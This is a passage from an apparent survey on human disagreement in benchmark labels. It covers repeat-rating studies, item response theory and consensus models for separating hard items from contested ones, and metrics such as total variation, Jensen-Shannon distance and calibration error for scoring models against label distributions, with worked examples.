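Written explanations were more useful for finding careless answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs and found that six answers on three pairs came from people who had misread the sentences. All six labels differed from the other raters' labels for those pairs. Carelessness therefore caused some of the spread, but apparently only a little.

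### Confidence ratings and several permitted answers

Confidence ratings can show whether a rater was torn between two answers, but Riedler and colleagues found that the ratings don't track disagreement closely. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which had just three evaluators, also found that they were only slightly more confident where they agreed.

Benchmark builders can also let raters choose every answer they find reasonable. Jiang and colleagues did this with 48 raters. If a rater chose two labels for a pair, each label counted as half a vote. Jiang and colleagues then averaged the votes across raters to get the pair's label distribution.

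When raters can accept more than one answer, splitting each rater's vote equally among the answers they accept and then averaging the votes discards some of the information. Suppose six of ten raters accept only yes and four accept both yes and no. The average is 80% yes and 20% no, the same as if eight accepted only yes and two accepted only no. But everyone accepts yes in the first case, while two raters reject it in the second. Benchmark builders should therefore also keep each rater's original set of answers.

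*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that raters chose a single label in 83% of responses. It concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than doubt within each person. These findings do not show that people would give the same answer if asked again.

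### Asking the same person twice

Repeat questioning can test that. If each person answers an item only once, a lasting difference of opinion looks the same as a momentary choice. With two answers from each person, a builder can separate them:

disagreement between people = inconsistency within a person + stable differences between people

This is exact on average if a rater's tendencies stay the same between rounds and the first answer does not influence the second.

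In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) chose 200 items on which earlier raters had disagreed, 50 from each of four tasks. They asked 16 online workers to label the items twice, two weeks apart. The last column applies the equation above to the results.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier answer | Stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
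| Positive or negative sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 points |

Overall, people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. People's inconsistency with themselves could therefore account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between them. Stable differences between people were largest for natural language inference, although Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the offensive language and sentiment tasks to be more subjective.

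Because some raters may find two answers equally good, choosing one label doesn't show that they have a settled view.

If the interval between rounds is too short, raters may remember their first answers, which makes stable differences look larger. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew. Even after a long interval, people can still agree more with their own earlier answers than with other people's. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people scored images again after five months. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.673 between different people.

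Raters' standards can also change between rounds. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either person's did with their own earlier scores. The equation above does not work here because it assumes that raters' tendencies stay the same.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) looks for stable differences between people without repeating any items. Each participant rated 30 emotional scenarios, which were randomly split into halves. The ways a participant's ratings differed from other people's in one half recurred in the other. This is evidence of lasting habits, but it cannot show whether someone would answer the same item the same way twice.

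Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose items. If people disagree with each other but each person answers consistently, the item is probably subjective. If individuals are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for natural language inference and 0.02 for whether a word refers to something. Their final categories, which they settled by discussion, had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement.

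## How a hard item differs from a contested one

An item that people answer inconsistently or with a low success rate may be ambiguous or just difficult. Suppose only 30% of test-takers match the answer key. The item may be hard, with a right answer that few people find. It may instead be contested, with no single right answer, in which case the 30% may be the people who prefer the answer in the key.

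A familiar puzzle is hard but has a clear answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. People who see the sum worked out accept the correct answer.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contested item from ThaiExam, a benchmark of Thai school and professional exams. Answering it takes no special ability. A doctor is hurrying to a badly injured patient when the national anthem starts, and custom in Thailand is to stand still for it. The options include running on regardless and running on by a route where nobody can see. The answer marked correct is the hidden route, but a reader could easily defend running on regardless.

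An item can also be both hard and contested. One MMLU question asks for the second most common infection that patients catch in hospital. Few people without medical training would know, but medical training isn't enough to settle the answer, because the ranking varies by place and year. Truong and colleagues cite one source in which pneumonia and surgical-site infections tie for first at 21.8%, and another in which surgical-site infections come second at 22%, behind urinary infections at 32%. The benchmark's marked answer is ventilator-associated pneumonia, which comes third in the second source at 15%.

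People with greater ability are more likely to answer 5 cents, but greater ability does not bring people to agree about the anthem. Even a specialist who knows the infection figures has to choose which ones to use.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes how the chance of answering an item correctly changes with ability. The version with two values per item is

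chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering the item correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of ability to 1. An ability of 2 is then two standard deviations above average.

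| Item | a | b | Success at ability 0 | At ability 2 | At ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and clear | 1.5 | 2 | 5% | 50% | 82% |
| Almost flat | 0.05 | 2 | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| Reversed | −1.5 | 2 | 95% | 50% | 18% |

For the hard item at ability 3, a × (ability − b) is 1.5 × 1, or 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is 0.22, the chance of success is 1/1.22, or 82%. Average test-takers nearly always miss this item, but it separates good test-takers from very good ones. A correct answer on the almost flat item provides almost no information about ability.

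A flat item can have a success rate well away from 50%. If about 30% of test-takers match the key whatever their ability, the formula can reproduce this with a discrimination (a) of 0.05, but only if the difficulty (b) is about 17. That difficulty is far above anyone's ability, yet even weak test-takers succeed almost a third of the time. The difficulty value therefore means little when discrimination is close to zero.

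To estimate these values, researchers start with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table most probable. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination.

Another version, described in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), allows for guessing by changing the chance of success to c + (1 − c) × the original chance, where c is the guessing rate. With four options and a guessing rate of 25%, the chance of success on the hard item would be 29% at ability 0 and 63% at ability 2, so b would no longer be the ability at which the chance is 50%. The paper reports no consistent improvement as formulas use more values per item.

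### What low and negative discrimination suggest

Discrimination near zero means matching the key has little to do with ability. This can happen with a contested item if people's preferences are unrelated to their ability, as they may be for the anthem. It can also happen when a question is missing information, because everyone has to guess.

Negative discrimination means that stronger test-takers match the key less often than weaker ones. The obvious explanation is that the key is wrong. If the hard item in the table had two options and the key listed the wrong one, each success rate p would become 1 − p, which gives exactly the figures for the reversed item.

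Neither pattern proves a fault, however. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks and flagged six of the 165 GPQA-Diamond questions they analysed. They attribute the pattern to tempting wrong answers, which lead stronger models to agree on a plausible mistake, while weak models guess almost at random and are sometimes right. A four-option item with a correct key could then have a success rate of 25% among weak models and 10% among strong ones. This explanation is uncertain because Land and Bikel assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct and did not have specialists check the six flagged questions.

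A model can also be unusually good or bad at particular items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents this by giving each model and item a position in a shared space. For a given ability and difficulty, a model is more likely to succeed on items close to its position. An item that favours some weaker models could have low or negative discrimination without being faulty.

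Good discrimination does not prove that an item is uncontested either. As Bowman and Dahl warned, a model can match the key just by predicting the popular answer. If stronger models are better at this, the item will separate strong models from weak ones even though its key leaves out a defensible answer.

The values themselves may be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items than the human exams that psychometricians developed the standard software for. The models' abilities may also cluster instead of spreading out evenly.

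### Items that depend on more than one ability

An item can have an odd discrimination because it tests something different from the rest of the benchmark. Researchers can allow for this by modeling each test-taker as having several abilities and giving each item a separate discrimination for each ability.

*BenchMIRT*, which the AI research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, works this way. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite, but the software did not have this information. It still found the same two main dimensions every time Ai2 ran the analysis, and Ai2 identifies them as safety and general reasoning.

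Some benchmarks did not fit their usual category. Scores on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, followed general reasoning scores much more closely than safety scores. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

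Models with stronger general reasoning got lower scores on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because Ai2's scoring counts refusing or failing to provide the knowledge as the desired response. An analysis that measured only reasoning could give many of these questions negative discrimination, and a builder who removed them would discard questions that work as intended.

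*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, applies item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and a larger set of 192 models, partly because different benchmarks often duplicate one another.

### Choosing the most informative items

Item response theory can also shorten a test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-value formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then chooses different items for each new model:

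1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Give it the unused item that is most informative at that ability.
3. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of items.

If p is the model's chance of success, the information from an item is a² × p × (1 − p). The hard item, with a = 1.5, gives 0.56 at ability 2 but only 0.10 at ability 0, where the model will almost certainly fail. The almost flat item gives 0.0006 at ability 2, about 1/900 as much as the hard item.

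Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models at 61 to 94 points during training and compared it with choosing items at random and reporting accuracy. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Items per benchmark | Ranking error, random | Ranking error, Fluid | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
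| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ranking error measures how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests the same capability. Fluctuation measures how much the score changes between successive points in training. Fluid Benchmarking was better on both, though its advantage in ranking was small with 500 items.

Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled items. In a 100-item MMLU test, it included an average of 0.01 items that MMLU-Redux lists as mislabelled, compared with 0.75 for random selection. This is useful, but a method that avoids items with low discrimination will also avoid contested items with low discrimination, so a benchmark could lose them without anyone deciding to remove them. Hofmann and colleagues counted mislabelled items, not contested ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

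The method also depends on the models used for fitting. If none of them solved an item, the data cannot show how hard it is or whether it has a right answer. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting as stronger models appear.

### Finding faulty items

Truong and colleagues used a related idea to find bad items in nine benchmarks. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others, so the correlation between any two items should not be negative. They averaged each item's correlations with all the others, then gave the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark to reviewers, who included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist specialising in maths tests.

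The reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) as faulty on one benchmark, the highest rate among the nine. This rate doesn't show how many faulty items the method missed.

Truong and colleagues include ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors under "faulty", and they place the anthem question among the ambiguous ones. Another ThaiExam question in that category describes a hungry boy selling garlands at a red light. Giving him money, buying a garland and giving him a snack are all defensible, but the keyed answer is to first consider how much money you have. The reviewers were right that neither question has one objectively correct answer. But if a builder wants to measure familiarity with Thai social norms, the disagreement may be a reason to change the key or scoring method rather than remove the questions.

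Some flagged items had a more specific problem. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a story about a scheming South Asian businesswoman. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better because their stories did not stereotype anyone. In this case, the negative relationship between ability and score was a sign of a bad item.

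Grading errors can also make an easy item look hard. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found faults in about 30. Roughly 28 of these faults were grading errors, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong answer key.

Land and Bikel tried to separate hard items from items with wrong keys more directly. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items and used a formula that includes a ceiling, the success rate an extremely able model would reach on an item. The ceiling should be near 100% for a hard item with a correct key, since a sufficiently able model would solve it, and much lower for an item with a wrong key.

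For each item, the method compared how well a ceiling of 100% and a ceiling of 0% explained the answers. It flagged the 874 items for which the lower ceiling fitted better. GPT-5.4, which judged the items in place of people, classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, but this figure leaves out any that GPT-5.4 called subjective.

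The method was less decisive about contested items, which have no stable best answer. Most of them ranked lower on the list, among less suspicious items. In a manual check, Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged the answer key correct when "subjective" would have been a better verdict, so the figures may undercount contested items.

Using more models makes the search more reliable. With all 114 models, 98% of Land and Bikel's 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, again excluding subjective ones. With seven models, the figure fell to 71%. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes.

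### Treating answers as unordered choices

All of these methods need an answer key because they record only whether each answer is right or wrong, which is less information than the original choices contain. A defensible answer that is not in the key counts as wrong.

The nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972, keeps those choices separate. It gives every answer a popularity and a slope. Answers with higher slopes become more common as ability rises:

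chance of choosing an answer = exp(slope × ability + popularity) / (sum of the same expression over all the answers)

The model does not need an answer key. Two invented items, each with answers A, B and C, show how this helps. On the hard item, A has a slope of 1.5 and a popularity of −1, and both values are 0 for B and C. On the contested item, A and B have slopes of 0.5, C has a slope of −1, and all three have the same popularity.

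| Item and answer | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: A | 1% | 16% | 79% |
| Hard: B and C, each | 50% | 42% | 11% |
| Contested: A and B, each | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Contested: C | 91% | 33% | 2% |

Able test-takers move towards a single answer on the hard item, but on the contested item they reject C and still split between A and B. If the key were A, even the most able test-takers would never score above 50% on the contested item. This may partly explain Land and Bikel's weaker results on contested items, because neither a ceiling of 0% nor one of 100% fits this pattern well.

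The pattern does not prove that both answers are defensible. B could be a tempting mistake, like the wrong answers that may have attracted strong models on GPQA. The anthem question raises a different problem. All its slopes may be near zero, and the shares would look the same if everyone were guessing. Asking people twice, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, can help tell guesses from settled views.

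Another approach is to keep each rater's scores separate. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes disagreement between raters as a source of variation that item difficulty and model ability don't explain. When several raters score each model's answers, an analysis can estimate how strict each rater is and how much raters differ on particular items.

### Estimating a key from agreement

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they study a community's beliefs without knowing the answers in advance. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), estimates an answer key from how much people agree with one another and tests whether they share a key at all.

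The basic model assumes that everyone draws on the same key and answers independently. Each rater has a competence, the chance of knowing the answer to any question, and guesses the rest of the time. On yes/no questions, two raters match whenever both know the answer, and otherwise half the time by luck. This gives

competence of one rater × competence of the other = 2 × match rate − 1

Suppose raters A and B match on 74% of questions, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. The products of their competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is A's competence squared, so A's competence is 0.8. The same method gives 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

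The votes can then be weighted by accuracy. With guessing included, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 75%. If A answers yes and the other two answer no, A's vote favors yes by 9 to 1, while the other two votes together favor no by 4 × 3, or 12, to 1. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the key is "no" is 12/(12 + 9), or 57%.

Researchers can also use the theory to detect when raters don't share an answer key. Suppose four raters form two pairs that match 90% of the time within each pair but only 50% of the time across them. If all four shared a key, the matches within pairs would mean that everyone was highly competent. But then they would also match 90% of the time across pairs, so no set of competences fits both rates. In practice, researchers use factor analysis to look for one dominant pattern of agreement. They commonly accept that there is a shared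 key only if this pattern is at least three times as strong as the next one and no rater's competence is negative.

Romney and colleagues applied the test to what women in a Guatemalan city believed about illness. The women agreed well enough on which illnesses are contagious to support a single answer key, but not on which illnesses call for "hot" or "cold" remedies.

The MACE model of careless raters makes a similar assumption about how people answer, but it also assumes that all raters share one answer key. GLAD, a model that Land and Bikel used for comparison, assumes a shared key too, and it estimates raters' ability and items' difficulty from the labels alone. It therefore tends to treat an item that divides good raters as difficult, when the item may only be contested.

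Cultural consensus theory tests a whole set of questions at once, so a set can pass even if a few of its questions divide people evenly, and the calculation will still produce an answer for those. The estimated key can also repeat a popular error. If most people think the ball costs 10 cents, the key will be 10 cents, and people who correctly answer 5 cents will seem less competent. The theory suits questions about what a community believes, such as what a polite person does during the anthem. For a hard factual question, a benchmark builder still needs a proof or a reliable source.

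### Difficulty for models and for people

Difficulty always depends on who takes the test. Trying out every item on people is expensive, so estimating difficulty from AI models would be useful if the estimates matched difficulty for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using exam questions that students had already answered. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting difficulties with the students' results.

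| Exam | Items | Rank correlation between model and human difficulty | Items among the hardest third for people that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the items have the same order of difficulty for models and people, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was low on every exam, especially the medical one, partly because many questions were too easy for the models. When nearly all the models solve an item, its estimated difficulty depends on one or two mistakes. The 21 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5, so even fewer questions would probably be hard for a group of only newer models.

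Items that were easy for people but hard for models were rare. Of the third of items that people found easiest, at most 1.3% on any exam were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. One example from elsewhere is the Winograd sentence about coffee that "got full of ink", which most models in the platinum project misread.

Asking models to predict difficulty worked little better. Even when the models saw the correct answer, their predictions correlated with the students' results at 0.28 on average. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the stronger GPT-5 reached 0.34. Models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Li and colleagues also told models to answer as weak students would, but this typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

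A builder who needs to know how hard an item is for people therefore has to test it on people. Li and colleagues studied exam questions with fixed answers, so their results do not show whether models and people also differ on which items are contested.

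## Scoring models when people give several answers

Even with enough labels to know how an item divides people, a benchmark builder still has to decide what a model should do with it. Suppose 70 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 30 do not. The builder could reward a model for:

- choosing the majority label, "toxic"
- choosing any defensible answer
- matching the label distribution of 70% to 30%
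- recognising that the comment divides people

### What each target rewards

The table compares four models that label many comments with this split. It assumes that both answers are defensible.

| Model's behaviour | Matches the majority label | Matches a random rater | Gives a defensible answer | Gap from the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "toxic" | 100% | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
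| Says "toxic" 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 100% | 0 |
| Says "toxic" half the time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 20 points |
| Never says "toxic" | 0% | 30% | 100% | 70 points |

The 58% is the chance that the model and the rater both say "toxic" (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) plus the chance that both say "not toxic" (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). Accuracy therefore penalises a model for answering in the same proportions as people, whether the key is the majority label or one rater's opinion. A model scores best by always giving the more popular answer, even on a 51–49 item.

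Giving credit for any defensible answer follows Guerdan and colleagues' definition of true performance. This rule treats all four models alike, which suits a builder who only wants to catch indefensible answers. But a 70–30 vote does not show that the minority answer is defensible.

A single label can't show whether a model identifies an item as contested, so the model has to report probabilities or have an option such as "people would disagree". Plank lists entropy correlation as one measure, which tests whether a model's probabilities are more spread out on items where people's labels are more spread out. It doesn't take into account which answer is most popular. If 70% of people label a comment "toxic" and the rest label it "not toxic", a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 30% has the right entropy but favours the minority answer.

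A model can also come close to the human shares and still misjudge which items are more contested. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two items to which 33% and 40% of people answer yes. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by only 7 points on each item, but it ranks the wrong item as more contested. A model that predicts 15% and 40% is off by 9 points on average but ranks the items correctly.

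### Distances between distributions

To score a match with the label distribution, evaluators need a distance between two sets of probabilities. In these formulas, p is the share of raters who chose an answer, q is the model's probability for that answer, and m is the average of p and q:

total variation distance = ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all the answers)

Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all the answers

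Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ × divergence from p to m + ½ × divergence from q to m)

On an item that splits people 50–50, several models would score as follows:

| Model's probabilities | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | infinite | 0.46 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

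For the model that is certain, total variation is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because the model gives no probability to the second answer, which half of the people chose. That answer's term is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0), which grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, 75% and 25%, which is above zero for both answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average is 0.144 for the people and 0.288 for the model. The mean of the two is 0.216, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root, 0.46.

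Models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a few probabilities near zero can dominate an average Kullback-Leibler divergence. On the story items in ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues found that the language model BERT-base had an average divergence of 3.80, while giving both answers equal probability scored 0.41. By Jensen-Shannon distance, the model and the equal split both scored 0.32.

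As with entropy, the score depends on the base of the logarithm. The maximum Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.83 with natural ones. Some papers also leave out the square root and call the result Jensen-Shannon divergence. Nie and colleagues' averages are consistent with each other only if they used base-2 logarithms for entropy and natural ones for Kullback-Leibler divergence.

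None of these distances accounts for the order of scores on a scale. Wasserstein distance does, by measuring how far a model's probability would have to move along the scale to match people's scores. Suppose five raters give a comment a 2 and five give it a 4. Total variation is 1, the maximum, both for a model that is certain of a 3 and for one that is certain of a 5, because no rater gave either score. Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second.

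In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) used Wasserstein distance to score rating scales in a competition on learning from disagreement. They dropped cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, because a 2024 study led by co-author Giulia Rizzi had found that it behaves counterintuitively. Cross-entropy equals Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the human labels, so a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous item but 0.69 when people split evenly between two labels.

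### Soft accuracy and small groups of raters

Subtracting total variation from 1 gives a soft version of accuracy, which measures how much the two distributions overlap. On the 70–30 comment, a model that is certain of "toxic" gets 0.70 and one that reports 70% gets 1. Ordinary accuracy counts only the more probable label, so it gives both models a score of 1.

Other familiar scores, such as the F-score, also have soft versions. The F-score combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) tested both versions on random predictions centred on 0.5, some close to it and others spread towards 0 and 1. The ordinary F-score, which first turns every prediction into a yes or no, stayed constant, while the soft F-score fell as the predictions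 moved further from the human labels.

All soft scores depend on how many raters supplied the labels. If a population is split 50–50 and a model predicts exactly that, the average total variation distance between its prediction and the raters' votes is still 0.19 with five random raters and 0.04 with 100. An evaluator who does not know this lower limit may mistake sampling noise for a weakness of the model.

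Total variation can also reward overconfidence when there are few raters. If 70% of a population would say yes, a prediction of 80% gets a slightly lower (better) average score against five raters (0.167) than the correct prediction of 70% (0.173). With one rater per item, the best prediction is 100%. The Brier score, which squares the difference between p and q, is safer for datasets with few labels per item because predicting the true share always gives the best average score.

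### Calibration when people disagree

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that calibration error is misleading when the answer key is a majority label. Suppose people split 70–30 on each of 100 comments, and a model gives the popular answer 70% every time. That answer always counts as correct, so the model has 100% accuracy at 70% confidence, a calibration error of 0.30. To reduce the error to zero, the model would have to report 100%, which would hide the disagreement.

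Baan and colleagues tested the argument on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI by comparing the language model RoBERTa with an imaginary model that always reports the exact human distribution. They also adjusted RoBERTa with temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Exact human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
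| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average gap in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By the usual measure, the exact human distribution is the worst calibrated of the three. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but only about 15% of its distance from people's answers. It led to fewer very poor predictions but also fewer perfect ones. These results are close to the best the method could achieve, because Baan and colleagues chose the strength of the correction on the test data.

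They propose measuring total variation on each item instead. To see what a good result would look like, they drew 20 of the 100 human votes for each item and scored those as if they were a model's prediction. With or without temperature scaling, RoBERTa made large errors on individual items much more often than the 20-vote samples did.

Ordinary calibration is still useful when people disagree, because a model's confidence can mean either how sure it is that an answer is the most popular or what share of people would give that answer. Ni and colleagues describe an item that splits people 60–40. A model that is 100% confident in the majority label has no calibration error on this item, but its confidence doesn't show that 40% of people chose the other answer. Expected calibration error is a fair test of the first kind of confidence, but it misleads evaluators who treat it as a test of the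 second.

### Model scores on ChaosNLI

The first ChaosNLI results, from 2020, are now mainly of historical interest. Nie and colleagues compared nine language models' predicted probabilities with the 100 human labels for each item. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) and accuracy against the new majority label.

| | SNLI distance | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI distance | MultiNLI accuracy | Stories distance | Stories accuracy |
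|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.38 | 54% | 0.30 | 46% | 0.32 | 51% |
| DistilBERT | 0.24 | 70% | 0.31 | 51% | 0.31 | 61% |
| BERT-base | 0.23 | 73% | 0.31 | 56% | 0.32 | 65% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.22 | 79% | 0.31 | 64% | 0.21 | 84% |
| Second human panel | 0.06 | 94% | 0.07 | 86% | 0.04 | 97% |

The baseline gives every label equal probability, and its accuracy is the share of items with the most common label. On MultiNLI, none of the nine models came closer to the human distribution than this baseline, although RoBERTa-large was 17 points more accurate. DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy on both sets of sentence pairs but the best Kullback-Leibler divergence of any model, probably because it was less certain and this measure heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. The models were also trained on single labels, so they had not been trained to reproduce a distribution.

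In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues repeated the comparison with six newer models from the Llama and Mistral families. All six came closer to the human labels than equal probabilities did, including on MultiNLI. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, and two models the team trained from scratch improved steadily during training. But every model was still much further from the human labels than the second human panel was.

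Accuracy was still modest, with the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, matching the new majority label on 70% of the MultiNLI pairs and 67% of the SNLI pairs. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs it got wrong and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the first sentence says "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people, while the other 69 chose contradiction.

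These were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The results may not apply to assistants or to the much stronger models released since.

### Stated shares and sampled answers

Ni and colleagues tested models after that further training. They compared two kinds:

- models trained with human feedback, which learn to give the responses that people prefer
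- models trained with verifiable rewards, which learn from tasks such as maths and coding, where software can check the answer

The models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest pair was DeepSeek-V3, trained with human feedback, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with verifiable rewards. The smaller models in the second group were trained on R1's output.

The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts. For each, Ni and colleagues used 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which the less popular answer had between a third and half of the votes. They obtained a model's distribution either by asking it what share of people would say yes, or by asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers.

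Stated shares were closer to the human shares than repeated answers were in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested items. This suggests that a model may have information about disagreement that its own answers do not show. Repeated answers were better for identifying the majority label.

The next table gives the average error in the stated shares on contested items when the prompt had no worked examples. An error of 0.20 means a model was off by 20 percentage points. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels.

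| Dataset | Human feedback, immediate answer | Human feedback, reasoning first | Verifiable rewards | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

On all five datasets, the models trained with verifiable rewards did worse than the models that were trained with human feedback and reasoned before answering. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes it harder to represent several. They also read the reasoning on 40 items where R1 and V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of these, R1 reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while V3 took people's different backgrounds into account.

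The evidence for a general weakness is less convincing. The differences are only about 2 to 5 points, and on four datasets the models trained with verifiable rewards did better than human-feedback models that answered immediately. On random items, they were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons.

The choice of contested items also favours hedging. The less popular answer always has at least a third of the votes, so a model that said "50%" every time would never be more than 17 points off. That is a smaller error than any average in the table for the models trained with human feedback or verifiable rewards. The models trained with verifiable rewards may therefore have been less inclined to give answers near 50%, rather than worse at telling which items divide people.

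### Predicting particular raters

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised had two tasks. Teams could predict an item's label distribution, or predict how each individual rater had labelled it. The second task is often called perspectivist, because it preserves each person's point of view. These are the results for label distributions, where lower is better:

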